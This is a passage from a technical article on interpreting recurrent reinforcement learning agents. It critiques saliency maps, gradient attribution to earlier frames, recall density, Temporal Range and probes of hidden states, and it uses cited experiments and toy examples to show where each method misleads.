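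A salient ball can also mislead. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained non-recurrent Pong agents that received the last four frames together. The agents' saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one might hope. But the agents did no better than random ones when the opponent was invisible, even though it was still playing. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated, and the agents had apparently learned to read the ball's position from the paddle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that only changes to the game can expose such shortcuts. In one of their changes, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, which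 breaks the correlation.

The correlation can also make a map miss features the agent uses. An agent that used both the ball and the opponent's paddle could rely on one when an experimenter blurred the other. Both would then get low scores, even though blurring them together would ruin the agent's play. The hidden state can provide a similar backup for anything the agent has already seen.

### Shrinking the memory by 1%

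Greydanus and colleagues knew that their maps left out memory. They noted that an agent needs earlier frames to judge how fast the ball is moving, and they ran a first test of the LSTM's role. A cell state has no spatial layout to blur, so they shrank all its values by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. This weakens the carried state relative to the features of the current frame. In Pong and in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They found no clear pattern in Space Invaders.

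They call these results preliminary, because the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance just before contact. One could check this by shrinking the frame's features by 1% at the same moments. If that produced the same peak, the timing would not be specific to memory.

The test also can't show what the memory contains, since it weakens everything in the cell state by the same proportion. We can't compare its scores with those of a frame either. Suppose A's logit for "left" is 4 times the strength of the mark on its square, and that shrinking the carried marks by 1% weakens this mark by 1%. The logit falls from 4 to 3.96, for a score of ½ · 0.04² = 0.0008. Clearing the marks before step 3 makes A wait, for a score of 16. Both scores concern the same marks, but the second is 20,000 times larger because clearing the marks is a larger disturbance than shrinking them by 1%.

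*MemJev* (2026) includes a stronger test on a robot policy with a recurrent visual memory. It cleared the recurrent state before every decision and rebuilt it from the latest eight frames. In nine of the tasks, before the robot starts to act, a video shows the evidence it will need. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video, the policy succeeded 70.6% of the time with its memory intact and 30.6% of the time with the rebuilt state. The frames at that point could not have explained the difference, because they no longer contained the evidence.

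### How explanations based on saliency have fared

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers test the claims they draw from saliency maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only 3 came with a further experiment. Four of the 46 were Greydanus and colleagues' claims about Pong, none of which were tested.

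Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents without recurrence. They changed the state of the game and let it draw a new, valid frame, rather than blurring pixels. The first explanation was that Breakout agents learn to aim at "tunnels", gaps in the wall of bricks through which the ball can reach the top. A tunnel was highly salient in some frames. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the tunnel should have stayed salient when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. But its saliency fell when they moved it left and rose when they moved it right, and mirroring the whole scene didn't preserve the pattern either. This is good evidence against a general concept of a tunnel, but weaker evidence about aiming, because the test measured saliency maps and not where the ball went.

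In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes affected the agent's rewards, and resets and random numbers did the most harm, but the saliency of the score over time stayed much the same. The score did matter to the agent, as the saliency maps indicated, but the maps didn't show which changes to the score would do damage, or why.

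The third story was that the Amidar agent watches enemies that come close. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had little or no correlation with its saliency, although the story had looked convincing on video. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, this had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues expect parts of their method to carry over to recurrent agents, but warn that repeated edits would not work well because these agents can memorise. A single edit raises a similar difficulty. If an experimenter moves A's goal at step 3, A still acts on a hidden state formed when the goal was in its old place. To measure the goal's total effect, the experimenter has to make the edit from the first frame onward. In most games this would also change the agent's earlier actions, so it might be somewhere else by step 3. One solution is to replay a recorded series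 of frames with the same edit in each, and compare the result with that of editing only the last frame. Any difference between the two has to come through the hidden state.

The saliency formula itself causes some of the trouble. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) randomized the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should change at once, because the output layer most directly influences the choice of action, but maps made with the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little. Their formula adds up the changes in all the logits, so it responds to any disturbance, whether or not it affects the action the agent took. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement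 Learning* (2025) describes another remedy, which gives a feature a low score if disturbing it also affects the other actions. Both changes make a map more specific to one action, but neither alters the hidden state.

More recent work treats saliency more cautiously. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of whole objects, such as the ball or a paddle, and track the totals through training. They state that these totals alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they also test the agent's behaviour and repeat key results with other saliency methods. They compute the totals on a fixed set of 50 inputs. For a recurrent agent, an experimenter would also have to choose a hidden state for each input, and the totals could depend heavily on that choice.

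Fewer tools are made for recurrent policies, and *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that suitable ones are still lacking. It examines the hidden state directly and finds that, in fully trained policies, this state settles into cycles as the agent interacts with its environment. It concludes that such policies organise information as well as store it. A map of the current frame could not have revealed these cycles, because they span many time steps.

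### When the current frame is the right place to look

The current frame still matters. A could not have moved left at step 3 if the square beside it had been a wall, and the map marks that square correctly. An engineer testing whether a robot will stop when a person steps in front of it needs to know the effect of a new object in the latest frame, given whatever the robot was already doing. Even the DRC, which plans many moves ahead in Sokoban, has to read the boxes' current positions from the frame.

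The network's design also matters. In the Pong agent, everything in the frame passes through the LSTM before it affects the action. Other networks have a skip connection, which also passes the encoded frame straight to the layer that chooses actions. Such an agent can respond to a frame without storing anything about it, and a saliency map of the current frame fully captures that route. The frame may still not dominate, because the layer that chooses actions also receives the hidden state, and training determines how much weight each has.

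The best evidence for saliency maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, and the brightness of these pixels showed which action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained agents to imitate the expert. A control group received random hints, so those agents had to learn from the game itself. All the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly separated the groups in all three games by showing that the agents with useful hints were looking at the hint pixels.

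The maps also helped people with no expertise. In one test, 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and judged which had the more robust strategy. When the videos didn't show saliency, 35.5% chose the control agent, compared with 58.1% when they did.

The test suited the method because each hint was new, appeared in the current frame, and concerned the agent's next action. The hidden state could not easily replace the hint, so removing the hint from one frame had nearly the same effect as if it had never existed. If each hint had appeared five frames early, a recurrent agent could have stored it and followed it just as closely. Blurring the hint in the current frame would then have left the current action unchanged, and the map would have shown nothing at the top of the screen, although the agent still depended on the hints for every move.

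## What attribution to earlier frames shows and what it leaves open

An attribution map of the current frame leaves out any influence that reached the action through the hidden state. The natural fix is to trace that influence back to earlier frames. This is routine to compute, but the results are hard to interpret. The attributions often vanish for early inputs that mattered, and even when they don't, they don't show why the network is sensitive to an old frame.

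### The chain of derivatives

Let y_t be the logit of the action taken at time step t. A frame shown k steps earlier, x_(t−k), can affect y_t only through the hidden states in between, so the chain rule gives

∂y_t/∂x_(t−k) = ∂y_t/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) · … · ∂h_(t−k+1)/∂h_(t−k) · ∂h_(t−k)/∂x_(t−k)

The first factor is the logit's sensitivity to the latest hidden state, and the last is the old hidden state's sensitivity to the old frame. Between them are k factors, one for each step that the influence has to pass through. If each of those factors is 0.8, the influence shrinks like this:

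| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining influence | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

Small differences in the factor have large effects over many steps. With a factor of 0.99 per step, 90% of the influence remains after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. In a real network, each factor is a matrix that can shrink some directions of the hidden state and preserve others. The same network may therefore keep one fact for hundreds of steps and lose everything else within five.

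### Saliency that vanishes

In an LSTM, the decay depends mostly on the forget gate f_t, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale down the old cell state at each step:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t

Here c̃_t is the new content and i_t is the gate that admits it. If we ignore that the gates also depend on the past, the derivative of c_t with respect to c_(t−1) is just f_t. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a similar approximation to argue that the saliency of early inputs eventually disappears. Their formula also multiplies by the output gate at every step, which probably overstates the decay, because the cell state doesn't pass through that gate to reach the next step. An LSTM with a forget gate close to 1 could keep most of its gradient over many steps.

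Their experiments nevertheless show that the problem is real. They trained classifiers, not agents, on series of 100 time steps with 100 features each. They filled each series with random noise, then added 1 to every value in one block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They then measured how well the LSTM's saliency map overlapped with that block.

| Steps that contain the signal | Accuracy | Overlap score |
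|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 |

In the top row, the LSTM did little better than chance, so it had not learned to use the early signal, and the map correctly left that signal blank. The middle row shows a clear failure of the map. The LSTM could only have reached 98.6% by using steps 30 to 70, yet its map had no measurable overlap with them.

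Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone could not identify the task, so the useful signal came earlier. But more than 70% of the top tenth of inputs in the LSTM's map came from the rest period. Removing those inputs reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the top tenth in another network's map reduced it by 6%, so the LSTM relied more on the second set.

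The other network was the proposed remedy. At every step it feeds the LSTM a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, which gives the gradient a direct route back to the early ones. This improves the maps, but they then explain the new network, not the original. An agent with this design would also have to keep all its old frames, which a hidden state is meant to avoid.

A later remedy changes the training rather than the architecture. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) repeatedly replace the inputs that have the smallest gradients with random values and penalise the network if its output changes. On three synthetic datasets like those above, the saliency maps of an LSTM trained this way highlighted the signal wherever it lay. The gain did not carry over fully to a broader set of ten datasets, where the LSTM's plain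 gradient maps picked out informative inputs less precisely than a random ranking did, both with ordinary training (by 0.113) and with saliency guided training (by 0.119). The method also can't help explain an agent that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

### Why a small gradient does not prove lack of influence

Even without decay, the gradient can be zero for an input that determines the outcome. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower F from 1 to 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) describes this effect, known as saturation, as a central obstacle to understanding nonlinear networks.

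Memory makes saturation likely, because a network that protects a stored fact from noise has to make the stored value insensitive to small changes. Suppose that agent B's network codes a red lamp as c = 1 and a green one as c = −1 and stores tanh(5c), which is about 0.9999 for red and −0.9999 for green. The derivative of the stored value with respect to c is about 0.0009 for both colours, so a gradient map would leave the lamp almost blank, even though changing its colour reverses the agent's turn.

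The same is true of agent A's marks. Dimming the goal slightly in frame 1 changes none of them, so the gradient is zero, but erasing the goal from that frame delays A's move.

Integrated gradients, an established alternative, average the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. If the path runs from a green lamp to a red one, the average includes the steep part of the curve and recovers the full effect. But the method also evaluates the network on in-between colours that never appear in the game. It doesn't solve the LSTM's problem either, since its precision on the ten datasets was still lower than that of a random ranking, by 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.024 with the modified training. When a gradient is small, it is safer to replace the old frame with a different valid one and see whether the action changes.

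### Recall density and the paired games

With agents, experimenters can build games in which they know that old frames are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues did this with the paired games of POPGym Arcade, which by 2026 had grown to ten. To measure how agents use the past, they define a quantity called recall density. For an episode that has reached step n, they compute

G_i = Σ_a ‖∂Q(h_n, a)/∂x_i‖

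which adds up the sensitivity of every action's estimated value to every pixel of frame i. Dividing G_i by the sum over all frames gives that frame's share of the total. They then rescale each episode to the same length and average the shares over many episodes.

If a network's sensitivity to a frame were multiplied by 0.8 with each later step, then at the end of a 30-frame episode the last ten frames would account for about 89% of the total sensitivity, the middle ten for 10% and the first ten for 1%. If the network used only the current frame, that frame would account for 100%.

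The true value of a position in a fully observed game depends only on the current frame. Yet in every fully observed game, frames from the first two thirds of the episode received a considerable share of the attribution. The pattern held across seven types of memory and persisted under two other training algorithms. The agents could have ignored their memory, since a skip connection let the current frame bypass it. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing" and treat it as a fault in which the network assigns value to irrelevant history.

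The recall density alone doesn't establish that conclusion. A network may need several steps to compute its estimate, which would also make A's estimate depend on frames 1 and 2. Two other results make waste the more likely explanation in these games. In the pole-balancing game CartPole, the researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the network had to predict only the immediate reward. This needs no planning, but the old frames still had an effect. They also compared agents with and without memory on the fully observed games, and every type of memory reduced the average return. If the carried state had been preserving useful computation, as it does for the DRC in Sokoban, it should have raised the return. An average over ten games could still hide a benefit in one of them, such as Navigator, which involves finding a route.

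Recall density also includes changes that can't affect behaviour. If an old frame raises the value of every action by the same amount, it adds to G_i but doesn't change which action the agent chooses. The researchers' check with PPO, an algorithm that trains the action probabilities directly, mostly resolves this concern, because those probabilities were also sensitive to old frames.

### Poisoning the hidden state

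Wang and colleagues also tested the influence of old frames by altering them. They recorded episodes, added noise to a single early frame, and ran the network over the altered recording. They compared the action values at later steps, subtracting the average so that only differences between actions counted. In CartPole, one corrupted frame could still change the preferred action 50 and even 100 steps later.

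The noise might have mattered only because the image encoder had never processed such a picture. Another test left each picture intact and shuffled the order of the first few. The later action values again changed markedly, and that change had to come from the memory.

This is better evidence of influence than any gradient, because it shows an old frame changing an action while all the later frames stay the same. It is weaker evidence about ordinary play, where frames are neither noisy nor out of order, and the published results are individual examples. Poisoning also doesn't show that the carried content was useless, because any network that carries useful work forward will also carry its mistakes. If an experimenter put a false goal in A's first frame, for example, A would carry false marks into the later steps and might follow them the wrong way.

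Sensitivity to old frames can even arise in a memory that has had no training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave recurrent networks random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers around them. In a linear network of this kind that starts from zero, the hidden state is

h_t = Σ_i A^(t−i) · B · x_i

where A and B are fixed matrices. The sum includes every past input, and A alone determines how quickly each one fades. The frozen networks supported recall over hundreds of steps, and the agents often performed about as well as agents with trained memories. So a long tail of old inputs can come from the architecture, without any pressure to remember them. The trained layers may ignore that tail, turn part of it into a stored fact, or let a little of it leak into the action for no good reason.

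### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce an agent's look-back to a single number. They take a window of T frames and give each frame i a weight w_i, the average sensitivity of all later outputs in the window to that frame. The Temporal Range is the average distance from the frames to the end of the window, weighted by sensitivity:

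range = Σ_i w_i · (T − i) / Σ_i w_i

They trained agents with four types of recurrent network: a GRU, an LSTM, Long Expressive Memory (LEM) and a linear oscillatory state-space model (LinOSS). The tasks included CartPole, in which the current observation is nearly enough to choose an action, and a version of it that hides some of the variables. In a third task, Copy, the agent must repeat the observation from exactly k steps ago.

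| Task | GRU | LSTM | LEM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.9 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| CartPole, some variables hidden | 4.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Copy, k = 1 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| Copy, k = 10 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 16.7 |

According to the paper's summary, the range "remains small in fully observed control", but only the GRU's range fits that description. For LinOSS, hiding variables made almost no difference. In the Copy task with a true lag of 1, LEM had a range of 10.6, even though it earned 97.5% of the maximum return and so must have been copying the right observation.

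Much of that discrepancy comes from the definition. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prove that the range of a perfect copier equals k, but the proof counts only the final output. Their experiments average over all the outputs in the window and still measure every distance to the window's end. Take a perfect copier with k = 1 and the 32-frame window they used. Each frame affects only the next output, so averaging over the T − i later outputs makes w_i proportional to 1/(T − i). Multiplying by the distance T − i cancels this, and every frame except the last adds the same amount to the numerator:

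range = 31 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/31) ≈ 7.7

The same calculation gives about 18.4 for k = 10. LEM's scores of 10.6 and 16.6 are not far from those of a perfect copier, but neither score is the number of steps the agent looks back. The calculation also shows that if an agent has any sensitivity to past frames, and that sensitivity depends only on a frame's age, its range can't be below 7.7. The GRU's 1.9 on CartPole presumably means that its sensitivity varied over the window.

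The measure also leaves out the current frame and divides by the total influence of past frames. An agent that relies 99.9% on the current frame can therefore have the same range as one that relies mostly on the past. A range of 10 on CartPole describes how the influence of past frames is spread over time, but not how large that influence is.

### Rebuilding the state from a short window

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed their old frames. At every step they cleared the hidden state and rebuilt it from the last m observations, with m between 1 and 64. On CartPole, the LSTM had a range of 9.6 but did best with a window of one frame, as did the GRU. LEM did best with four frames and LinOSS with 64. The LSTM's average over all window sizes was only 74% of its best score, so its long look-back apparently hurt its performance.

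A second test used ranges estimated with small LEM networks to set the windows for larger ones. On a noisy version of CartPole with hidden variables, the larger network scored 0.47 when it carried its state normally and 0.95 when it rebuilt the state from 14 frames. On the Copy task with k = 10, it scored 0.56 normally and 0.98 when it rebuilt the state from 18 frames. Halving the windows reduced the scores for the rebuilt states to 0.64 on CartPole and 0.05 on Copy.

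The paper takes the drop with half windows as evidence that the range identifies how much history an agent needs. In the Copy task, however, the half window contained nine frames and excluded the observation from ten steps ago, so any agent would have failed. The improvement with full windows is more informative. Deleting the older history nearly doubled both scores, which suggests that what the networks carried over from before the window hurt their performance.

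### Three sources of sensitivity

When an action is sensitive to an old frame, the hidden state may hold a stored fact, as in B, a carried-over computation, as in A, or old content that decays slowly and serves no purpose. A fourth invented agent, D, balances a pole, and each frame shows the pole's position and speed. D's hidden state loses a fifth of its old content at each step, and a little of the rest reaches the layer that chooses the action, because training never strongly penalized this. The residue is an unused trace if it never changes D's choice, and a source of error if it sometimes does.

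A gradient can be equally large in all three agents, so no summary of gradients can tell them apart. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues more broadly that methods which give each input a flat score can't faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole.

A window test identifies D, which plays just as well with one frame, but it doesn't distinguish A from B. At step 3, both need a window of three frames, B because the window must include the frame showing the lamp, and A because its network needs nine ticks to extend its marks. Repeating the current frame three times separates them, as in the earlier reset, because the rebuilt state contains A's marks but not the colour of B's lamp.

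| Agent | Source of sensitivity | State rebuilt from the current frame alone | State rebuilt from three copies of the current frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Stored fact | guesses | guesses |
| A | Carried-over computation | waits | goes left |
| D | Slow decay | plays as well as before | plays as well as before |

Real agents may need many more copies, and a long run of identical frames can itself disrupt them, as it did the DRC.

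Another approach is to swap histories. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes robot experiments that hold the current input fixed and replace only the record of the past, using material from the same episode or a different "donor" episode. The same-episode swap can serve as a control for the disturbance that any replacement causes. In B's case, the donor would be an episode with the other lamp colour. If B then turns the other way, the memory steers the action rather than merely disturbing it. A donor from an identical maze, taken one step later, would make A move sooner without giving it any new fact about the maze.

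Clearing or replacing the state measures how much a trained agent relies on its past, which may be more than the task requires. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) studied agents that carry a learned summary of earlier events alongside a buffer of recent ones. On two of the tasks, these agents performed far worse after the summary was reset than agents trained without one, although both had the same buffer, because they had never learned to manage with the buffer alone. To find out what the task requires, experimenters have to train a second agent without the old frames. *MemJev* reports that its robot policy succeeded 57.3% of the time when trained with its recurrent memory and 38.2% when trained on only the last eight frames. The gap shows that the older history helps, but not whether the policy carries it as a stored fact or as part of a computation.

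Training can also provide evidence about slow decay. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) kept a drone's memory but stopped the learning signal from passing back through it. This barely hurt performance when the drone received its exact velocity, but the signal helped when the velocity was noisy or hidden. If an agent learns just as well without that signal, it probably didn't need training to shape its memory, and any sensitivity to old frames is more likely to be a by-product. But the agents with frozen networks also learned without the signal, and they still used their memories to solve tasks that required them. An experimenter would therefore still have to remove the old frames and see whether the agent plays any worse.

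## Why decoding the past does not show that the agent remembers it

Unlike attribution methods, which trace an action back to the frames that influenced it, a probe tests whether the hidden state contains traces of an old frame. Those traces may not influence anything. Suppose agent B saw a red or green lamp at step 1, and a probe can still read the lamp's colour from B's hidden state two steps later. B does remember the colour, but the probe's success isn't enough to show it.

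An agent remembers a fact if it retains information from an earlier frame and uses that information when the current frame lacks it. It may use the information at a later step. B does not use the colour at step 2, but the colour it holds then determines its turn at step 3, so it remembers the colour at both steps. After the turn, the same probe may decode the colour just as well, even though B no longer uses it. The definition also limits which environments can test memory. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) treats an environment as unsuitable if the best action never depends on past information, which rules out fully observed tasks.

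To get from a successful probe to the claim that the agent remembers, all of the following must be true:

1. The hidden state contains the information.
2. The information arrived through the hidden state carried over from earlier steps, not through the current frame.
3. It is in a form that the rest of the network can read.
4. The agent's actions depend on it.

### When the probe supplies the answer

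A probe can score well without finding anything. If the lamp is red in 90% of episodes, a probe that always answers "red" is right 90% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this with a measure called recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

Here m is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe that identifies this lamp's colour 92% of the time has a recovery of only 0.2. Allchin also puts each episode entirely in the probe's training data or entirely in its test data. Frames from one episode resemble each other, so a probe trained on some of them might match the rest to that episode and output its label.

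Larger decoders can add information they learned in their own training. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to navigate houses, then trained a decoder to draw the floor plan from an agent's hidden state. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent could not see the second wall. The decoder had presumably learned from other houses that such walls tend to come in pairs.

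As with belief probes, it helps to compare trained agents with untrained ones, because the decoder can learn the same regularities in both cases. The predicted floor plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average for the trained agents and by 12.5% for agents with random weights.

### When the current frame gives the past away

The information may also be in the hidden state only because the network has just taken it from the current frame. Suppose that no box in a Sokoban level starts on a target. If a frame shows a box on a target, the agent must have pushed it there earlier. A probe for "has the agent already placed this box?" could then be right every time, even if an experimenter cleared the hidden state just before the network processed the frame. The agent doesn't have to remember the push, because it can be inferred from where the box is now.

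Current positions can also reveal past ones. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained an LSTM to steer a simulated drone past ten other aircraft. Linear probes on its hidden state recovered the drone's position 10 steps earlier and its distance from the nearest aircraft at that time. They scored 0.72 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They scored 0.55 to 0.64 for 30 steps earlier. Conrad and colleagues describe these past values as information that the current observation no longer provides directly.

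But each observation includes the drone's distances from the edges of the region, which determine its current position, and the drone flies only 1.5 metres in 10 steps. If its positions are spread evenly over the 20 × 20 metre region, guessing that it has not moved would score about 0.97 for 10 steps and 0.70 for 30. So the probes' scores for past position don't require memory.

The drone does need memory for other reasons. Its destination is visible for only 5 steps out of every 45, and an agent without recurrence succeeded in about 10% of episodes, even with just three other aircraft. But this doesn't show that every decodable fact about the past is part of the memory the drone needs.

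An experimenter can check whether decoded information came from memory by training the same probe on the current frame alone, or on an agent that has no memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) uses the second control at a fork where the result of an action depends on which version of the environment the agent is in. A decoder was trained to predict the next state from an agent's memory and its chosen action. For two recurrent agents, the decoder's error was 17% and 28%, compared with 46% and 48% for always guessing the most common next state. For an agent without memory, the decoder did no better than that guess. The recurrent agents must therefore have carried the information to the fork from earlier steps.

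### A history written in binary digits

Even when the information does come from the past, the network may have no use for it. Imagine a hidden state that consists of a single number, starting at 0. At each step the network halves the number and adds the latest input, which is either 0 or 1:

h_t = x_t + h_(t−1)/2

If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the hidden state is 1, then 0.5, then 1.25, then 1.625. In binary, 1.625 is 1.101, and these digits are the inputs in reverse order. Anyone who knows how many steps have passed can recover any finite history this way, as long as the hidden state is stored exactly. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so rounding would erase inputs more than about 24 steps old.

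Now suppose that the policy acts when h_t is at least 1 and otherwise does nothing. If the latest input is 1, h_t is at least 1 whatever came before. If the latest input is 0, the largest possible value is

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(t−1) = 1 − 1/2^(t−1)

which is always below 1. So the agent acts exactly when the latest input is 1.

| Inputs, earliest first | h_4 | In binary | Does the agent act? |
|---|---|---|---|
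| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1.625 | 1.101 | yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.000 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0.111 | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.000 | no |

A probe that can read binary digits recovers the whole history from an agent that behaves as if it had no memory at all.

Researchers often use linear probes to guard against this, on the grounds that a simple probe finds only what the network could easily read. The precaution doesn't work here, where the probe reads a single number and is therefore just one threshold. With random inputs, a threshold of 0.5 identifies the previous input 75% of the time, and the best threshold for the input before that is right 62.5% of the time. Both beat the 50% expected from guessing, although the policy uses neither input.

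If we lower the policy's threshold from 1 to 0.5, the agent acts whenever either of the last two inputs was 1. It now remembers each input for one extra step, although its hidden state has not changed. A probe of the hidden state alone would give the same result at both thresholds.

### What an untrained network retains

The binary example is contrived, but the frozen random networks that Wang, He and Jin tested also retained old inputs. The classic evidence that untrained networks can do this comes from echo state networks, where training changes only a linear readout. In *A Tutorial on Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jaeger (2002) fed random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 into a 20-unit echo state network and trained readouts to reproduce the inputs from 4, 8, 16 and 20 steps earlier.

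| Steps back | Mean squared error, input weights of ±0.1 | Mean squared error, input weights of ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0000047 | 0.000035 |
| 8 | 0.00070 | 0.000038 |
| 16 | 0.040 | 0.000034 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.0063 |

Always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.083, so with the larger input weights, the readout recovered about half the variation at 16 steps and nothing useful at 20. With the smaller weights, it recovered more than 90% even at 20 steps. Small inputs keep the units in the nearly linear part of their range, where old and new inputs add up without distorting each other much.

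Jaeger summarises such results in a measure called memory capacity. For each delay k, a readout y_k tries to reproduce the input from k steps ago, and r² is the share of that input's variance that it explains. The capacity is the sum over all delays:

MC = Σ_k r²(x_(t−k), y_k(t))

For independent random inputs, the capacity can't exceed the number of units, N. In exact arithmetic, a linear network with random weights reaches N with probability one, but rounding errors reduced the capacity of one such network with 400 units to about 120. Another 400-unit linear network, with specially prepared weights, came close to 400.

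The binary example fits this rule. Its hidden state has one unit, and its linear capacity, summed over all inputs including the current one, is exactly 1. The latest input contributes 0.75, the previous one about 0.19, the one before that about 0.05, and so on. The total is only 1 even though the unit's value encodes the entire history.

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory Capacity of Nonlinear Recurrent Networks*, show that memory capacity reveals little about a particular network. With large enough inputs, the units they study saturate at −1 or 1, so the state depends only on the latest input and the capacity falls to 1. With small enough inputs, the same network behaves linearly and has a capacity of N. Rescaling the input can produce either extreme without changing the recurrent weights. They conclude that the measure has no practical value. An untrained network of the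 same design is still a useful baseline for probes of a trained agent, but it should receive the same frames on the same scale.

A probe succeeds less easily when its target is something the network had to compute from its inputs. Allchin's agents receive a string of symbols, such as 0s and 1s. On about half the steps the agent chooses the next symbol, and on the others the environment draws one at random. In one task, the agent earns a reward if the finished string contains an even number of 1s. It sees every symbol, but no single observation shows whether the count so far is odd or even.

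A recurrent network can learn to track perfectly whether the number of 1s is odd or even when it is trained on the right answers. But under a weak reinforcement learning algorithm, a linear probe for odd or even was only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. A stronger algorithm raised this margin to between 13 and 20 points. Traces of the individual symbols don't help such a probe much, because no weighted sum of 0s and 1s shows whether the number of 1s is even. Decoding this label is therefore better evidence of what the agent has learned than decoding an old symbol.

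*ALER* (2026) also finds that a cue can be easier to decode from an agent's internal state than the action it implies. In its version of the T-maze, the correct turn depends on a cue at the start and on rules, one of which inverts the cue. On a combination of three rules, a probe decoded the cue from one of the agent's internal states with a score of 0.98, but scored only 0.70 for the correct turn. In successful episodes alone, the score for the correct turn rose to 0.87. The agent's failures probably came less from losing the cue than from not working out what it implied.

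### Probe accuracy and causal effect

To find out whether actions depend on decodable information, an experimenter has to intervene. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues did this for several probes on their Sokoban agent, a DRC(3,3). The probes' labels concern the agent's future rather than its past, but the same reasoning applies, because a network can contain either kind of information without acting on it.

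If p is a probe's weight vector and h is the part of the hidden state it reads, the probe's output is h·p. The researchers made the smallest edit that raises this output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

For probes with several possible answers, they also set the outputs for the other answers to zero. They then checked whether the agent's action changed to match. The best-case column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked.

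| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score | Edits that changed the action | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A high F1 score is evidently a poor guide to how much effect an edit will have. The F1 score for boxes is about a fifth higher than for the agent's own direction, but the box edits worked seven times as often. The "next box" probe predicted better than the probe for the agent's direction, but its edits had a slightly smaller effect.

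A more predictable agent does not necessarily have a better internal state. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a damaged policy may become easier to predict because it keeps failing in the same way.

The DRC does seem to use its plan for its own movements, although the table might suggest that it hardly does. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues directly edited the channels that carry the agent's planned movements, without a probe. These edits succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% at best for the earlier probe, which they measured in the same way. For box movements, the direct edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases, only slightly above the probe's 82.5%.

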